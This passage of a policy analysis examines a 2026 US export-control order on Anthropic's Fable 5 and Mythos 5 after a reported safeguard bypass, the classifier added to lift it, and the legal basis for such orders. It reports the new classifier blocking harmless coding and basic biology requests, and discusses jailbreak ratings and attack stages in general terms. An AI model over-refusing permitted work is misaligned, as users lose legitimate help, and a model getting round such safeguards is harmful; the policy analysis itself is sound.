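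Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. He didn't describe what CAISI had found before June 12.

### What brought Fable 5 back

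The published evidence doesn't support the view that Commerce gave way because tests showed that weaker models could do the same. The tests were Anthropic's, and its executives had already made the same argument on June 12 without persuading anyone.

A US official gave a different account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them the changes weren't good enough, so the company made more, and agency heads approved them one by one. Lutnick's explanation fits this account. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that he withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The tests of weaker models may have helped in private, but the stated grounds for lifting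 the controls were new safeguards and Anthropic's cooperation.

The main new safeguard was a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order looks weaker. However, this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and even very strong safeguards can fall short of what the NSA wanted.

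Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had shown could find the flaws in Amazon's report. The classifier therefore probably does very little to stop an attacker from finding those flaws. It reduces risk only if the technique could also have found flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, and the published tests don't rule that out.

The drawback was clearer. Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days, some users were complaining about restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's warning, but the biology complaints are harder to explain because the new classifier was meant to detect hacking.

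Lutnick also attached conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for the government to ask
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report any malicious activity to the government.

In its announcement, Anthropic added more specific promises to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

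Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. By September he was satisfied. "They've done what we asked," he told Axios in *Lutnick* (2026).

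### Finding flaws to repair them or to attack

The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* reports that Moussouris objected to calling Amazon's technique a bypass. In her view, the researchers had got the model to find, fix and test flaws, as defenders do every day, and nobody could remove that ability without making the model worse at legitimate security work. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter warning that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Defenders had a lot to lose, given Scientific American's report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to identify 271 flaws that it later fixed in its Firefox browser.

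The critics are right about many individual requests. A hospital engineer and a thief may submit the same code and ask the same question, and both would learn where the weak point is from a correct answer. Even a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anthropic accepts that attackers sometimes build exploits from public flaw reports or by studying security updates.

Its answer is to draw the line elsewhere. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories its classifiers use:

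| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by attacking it, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share to be safe |
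| Benign | Repairing simple or known flaws, debugging, installing updates | Allow, apart from false alarms |

These categories separate the stages of an attack, not good intentions from bad ones. An attacker who has found a flaw still has to write an exploit, get in, avoid detection and take something, and the later stages look much less like repair work. If Fable 5 helps him only with the first stage, he has to do the rest himself or with a weaker model. That may stop a novice, but a specialist who can write her own exploit loses only time. Epoch AI also found the clearest evidence of Mythos Preview's lead in exploit writing, so it makes sense to block that stage first.

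The line between the two kinds of flaw-finding is less secure. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other models can find, but not the very complex ones that usually take a top expert. A classifier has to judge how hard a flaw is to find, perhaps before the model has found it. The line also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a fair way to measure added risk, but the ratings become outdated as other tools improve.

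Filters make misuse harder but not impossible. Verified access does the same, because an attacker would have to steal an approved account to use Mythos 5. The critics' argument is therefore a sound objection to demanding a model that repairs code perfectly and can never help an attacker, but it doesn't show that safeguards are useless.

The government seems to have started by demanding safeguards nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. Many experts think no developer can meet that demand. The government later settled for a classifier that stops one technique nearly every time. The order also worked against verified access, because approved defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks over a problem with Fable 5's filters.

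*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a more orderly process. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce a reported bypass, try it on other companies' models, and rate it by how many kinds of request it unlocks, whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could use it. Depending on the rating, the response could range from a repair to identity checks to a shutdown. Under such a process, officials would have compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 before deciding whether to shut Fable 5 down. Testing might take a few days, so officials would also need a rule for what happens to the model in the meantime.

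### Who can stop a release

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often used such letters to block chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

It isn't clear that the law allows the order. Export controls fit a model's weights fairly well, but people who use Fable 5 never receive the weights, and Rozenshtein notes that the controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock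 of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

In a letter dated June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to one model and whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard. These are the right questions for judging marginal risk. At the July hearing, Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. He also said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the government's preferred path.

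That path comes from an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, a week before Fable 5's release. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The NSA runs classified tests to help decide which models qualify (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence or approval for a model (Alston & Bird, 2026).

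The Decoder reported that officials complained Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the order's clearinghouse existed. But the process was supposed to be optional, and agencies had 60 days to design the classified tests, so a company that wanted the whole system in place first would have had to wait until August. Anthropic had also told the government about the release several times, and a person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had received approval.

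The order's voluntary process soon became hard to refuse. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sobhan quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The accord that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29 is also voluntary.

California and the European Union have binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 makes the largest developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise the results when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law gives no official the power to hold back a model's release.

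The California law also sets a baseline by not counting a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook or an ordinary flaw scanner, but Anthropic's main argument in June, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, wouldn't be enough.

The EU's AI Act requires more evidence. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and must assess and reduce any risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.
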